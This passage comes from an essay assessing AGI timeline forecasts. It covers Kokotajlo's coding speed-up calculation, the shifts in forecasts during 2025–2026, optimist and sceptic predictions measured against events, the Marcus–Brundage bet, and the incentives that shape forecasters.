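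months = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo uses a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20, which gives 21 months, or spring 2028. The result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which nobody has measured well. A present speed-up of 1.2, the upper end of the range he takes from METR's second trial of developers, gives 33 months. A speed-up of 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, gives 44 months.

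Kokotajlo was struck that this method, one based on METR's time horizons and one based on AI companies' revenue gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent forecasters, because he chose the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project admits that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. It also announced that its forecasts now assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. It had previously been unclear about this, and some of its authors had assumed the opposite of what its documents implied. AGI could therefore arrive years after Kokotajlo's date without proving him wrong, if companies or governments slow AI down.

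### Why forecasts lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved in the same direction as those of other forecasters. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a number of public forecasters and finds that only one of them moved their AGI date earlier during 2025, while everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the date for a strong form of AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. That question's unusual standard includes assembling a complicated model car, so a system without good robotic control would fail it.

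80,000 Hours gives several reasons for the pessimism in 2025. When o1 and o3 appeared, many people hoped that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming would also make models better at messier work, as training them to follow instructions had generalised. The new models got much better at proofs and code but still could not reliably book a flight. One senior employee of an AI company said he now expected AGI later, because this kind of generalisation was one way he had thought progress might suddenly speed up.

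Much of the improvement also looked hard to repeat. More than two thirds of the gain from reasoning models seemed to come from giving them longer to think. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but there were not enough chips in the world to give every question 100 minutes. There was also little visible progress on continual learning. *AI 2027* had not properly allowed for improvements getting harder to find, and correcting this added a year or two to its forecast. Lifland also moved his forecast to a later date after METR's trial in which developers worked more slowly with AI.

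Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in early February 2026. Both were much better at long programming jobs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to four, partly because METR had improved its method and partly because new models continued the faster trend.

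He also lowered his estimate of the 80 percent time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That may be sensible, since nobody knows what horizon is enough. But it means that part of the shift came from his impression of one model, and impressions had misled many people a year earlier.

Some of the reasons for pessimism also turned out weaker than they looked. Running the best model for a long time is expensive, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. OpenAI spent about $4,500 a question on its first high score on ARC-AGI-1 and matched it a year later for $11 a question. Researchers argued that reinforcement learning does more than make models more reliable at tasks they could already sometimes do. Older models failed nearly all programming tasks that take people more than about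 ten minutes, however much thinking time the models got, but newer ones can do tasks that take people hours.

80,000 Hours doubts that the technology sped up as much as the change in mood implied. A tool that improves at an even pace can seem to leap forward when it becomes reliable enough to be worth using and millions of people adopt it at once. METR's November figures do suggest that progress in software was fast in 2026. The disappointment about messier work was partly justified, since the best model still fails more than half the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

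*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* notes that someone who weighs evidence properly should not be able to predict which way they will next change their mind. A forecaster who expects to shorten their timeline next month should shorten it now. Forecasters who respond to the same new model will move together, but they also copy one another. Kokotajlo, for example, estimates that the gain in coding speed doubles every five months. His own reading of the data gives a shorter doubling time, but he defers partly to Lifland and another researcher. Ten similar forecasts may therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would.

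### Optimists who were wrong

Herbert Simon, whose chess forecast was off by 30 years, made a bolder one in 1965, when he wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He had seen programs prove theorems in logic and assumed that similar methods would work for the rest of human thinking, but in 1985 computers still could not reliably recognise a cat. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

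Recent optimists have also missed their dates. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, of which five had come due by September 2026. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would soon be obsolete, Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. These are among the most widely publicized predictions about AI, so they are a poor sample of what careful forecasters expected. Amodei was early, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, while Hinton misjudged what radiologists do.

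In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. He has since given a later date, writing on 31 August 2026 that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) complains that journalists repeat such forecasts without mentioning the earlier ones.

Optimists who made detailed forecasts have done better. 80,000 Hours describes a study of predictions for 2025 by people who mostly expected AGI soon. On average, they were right about how well AI would score on tests. They underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting about $16 billion a year when it reached $30 billion.

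*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviews ten predictions that its author made in January and scored in August with help from two AI models. Each of five fields had one task that AI was thought to have about an 80 percent chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20 percent chance. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of the forecast. Several systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, and AI had solved more than a dozen open research questions. But it was unclear whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party, and none was close to organising a wedding with 100 guests. The overall estimate is that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than expected. The tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which probably favoured AI.

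The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that events up to the summer had moved at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed. At 75 percent of the scenario's speed, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that early 2026 would be about automated coding, but also that China would have merged its main AI projects by now, which has not happened.

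### Sceptics who were wrong

In April 2025 one sceptic forecast on an internet forum that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. The sceptic's main evidence was ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark on which the best models then scored below 5 percent. Nineteen months later, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent. The sceptic also called progress on self-driving cars dismal, and said most experts and superforecasters expected AGI in closer to 50 or 100 years than five or ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts are now 21 and 24 years away.

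The forecast has three years left to run and could still prove right. In the discussion that followed, the sceptic pointed out that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 would not prove AGI, and hoped that somebody would solve the test within a few years. But low scores were also taken in that discussion as a sign of slow progress, and scores have since risen too quickly to support that view.

The careful, averaged forecasts that people often recommend over the claims of enthusiasts have also lagged behind events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent, but AI reached that standard in 2025. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, panellists forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The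 experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at just over three hours.

The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case, because forecasters had predicted dates for its solution. In late 2025, the median forecast of 21 Metaculus users was December 2059. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the site's estimate was in the 2040s in July 2026 and about 2035 just before the proof. He adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. He also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said 35 days before the announcement that the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050". In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest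 problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

A forecast with a median of 2035 leaves some chance for 2026, so one early arrival doesn't refute it, but this was not the only one. On a separate Metaculus question, the median forecast among 61 people was that the next solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, a list that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would come in September 2031. OpenAI released a solution to another problem on the list, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Understanding AI notes. In this field, people expected results years or decades later than they came.

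Metaculus' stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), remains open. It requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result, and the median forecast from 17 people was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude, so his proof would probably not count. Some people did predict the proof, through foresight or luck. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet at even odds that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200.

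After the proof, opinion may have swung too far the other way. Within a week, prediction markets raised the chance of a solution to P versus NP before 2028 from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid progress, thought this was an overreaction. Errors about mathematics also don't carry over directly to AGI, since the forecasters who underestimated AI's ability to produce proofs did not underestimate its ability to plan weddings.

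Optimistic forecasts of AGI are easier to prove wrong than sceptical ones. Musk's prediction for 2025 had failed by the end of that year, but a forecast that AGI is decades away can be wrong for years before anyone can show it.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet about AI progress with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage's side is a fair bet only for someone at least 91 percent sure of winning. But both have promised to donate their money whatever happens, so the result decides only who picks the charities, and the odds are weak evidence of what either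 man believes.

The first four tasks are ones that an ordinary adult might manage:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.

Two need an expert:

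5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.

The last four are at the limit of human ability:

7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
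10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Ten separate specialised systems would not count, although some tailoring is allowed. A panel of judges will decide. A task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, for example with a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so AI does not need to have actually won a Pulitzer.

On 2 September 2026, the day before OpenAI released Astra, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved still looked to be "approximately zero". That is hard to defend for the tenth task. Claude formalised a very long new proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean and wrote much of the missing background theory. The judges would still have to run the agreed test, which requires formalising 20 papers from different areas without a failure, but a system that can formalise such a proof has a good chance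 of passing.

The fourth task is also close to being met, though AI systems can't yet handle "almost any new video game". Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, and Astra learned nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people. But *Hurtling through 2026* describes agents that won six games out of ten at the easiest level of the card game Slay the Spire 2 and none of 21 at a slightly harder level, even with a harness built for the game.

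For the ninth task, Anthropic's October paper on 3-SAT is a better candidate than the Riemann proof, because an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether a result in theoretical computer science is a paradigm-shifting discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

The evidence on the sixth task is mixed. Agents have rewritten programs of hundreds of thousands of lines, but they started from existing code that showed exactly what the new program should do. The task also requires "bug-free" code, a standard that few human programmers meet. Language models can discuss films and novels and draft briefs, but the bet requires them to do so reliably without inventing anything. Good books and screenplays look furthest off, since even enthusiasts complain about how agents write.

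So AI has probably met one task, is close to meeting another and has arguably met a third. Brundage needs it to meet eight of the ten. Even if AI manages all six of the ordinary and expert tasks, he still needs two of the last four, which most people could never do. He could therefore lose even if AI became as capable as a good lawyer who also programs. Marcus was the early favourite, at 83 percent, on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, and with 13 months left he probably still is. His victory would show that AI had not reached the level of the most talented people in several fields at once, but that falls well short of showing that AGI is not near.

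### What forecasters stand to gain

Company leaders profit when investors believe that AGI is close. Marcus points out that Musk's errors nearly always run in the direction that raises the value of his companies. Greg Brockman, whose company needs enormous sums for chips, said in spring 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI, but that percentage has no defined measure behind it. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang said AGI had already arrived, if it meant an agent that could make a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

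However, company leaders also see models months before outsiders do, and some have been right when outsiders were wrong. People who had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models in the autumn of 2026 had good reason to expect more AI progress in mathematics than Metaculus forecasters did. Company leaders' forecasts should be treated with some skepticism because they have products to sell, but they shouldn't be ignored, since these leaders are among the best-informed people.

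Professional critics have reputations to protect too. Marcus has written books and a widely read newsletter arguing that language models are deeply flawed, and he would lose standing if they turned into AGI. In arriving at a count of "approximately zero", he favours his own side, as he says Musk does. To his credit, he names tasks and dates, and he has twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars, though Musk has not answered. According to 80,000 Hours, Marcus and Yann LeCun once thought that a machine able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it was possible at all, and now think it is about ten years away.

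Independent forecasters face such pressures too. The AI Futures Project would get much less attention if it expected AGI in 2070. But when Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth by refusing. This is strong evidence that he is sincere, though not that he is right. Members of large survey panels have little to gain from predicting either an early or a late date, but they have little reason to keep up with a field that changes every month.

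Three of these forecasts share a deadline of 31 December 2027. By then, Legg's Minimal AGI and Musk's superhuman digital worker must exist, and AI must have completed the eight tasks that Brundage needs.
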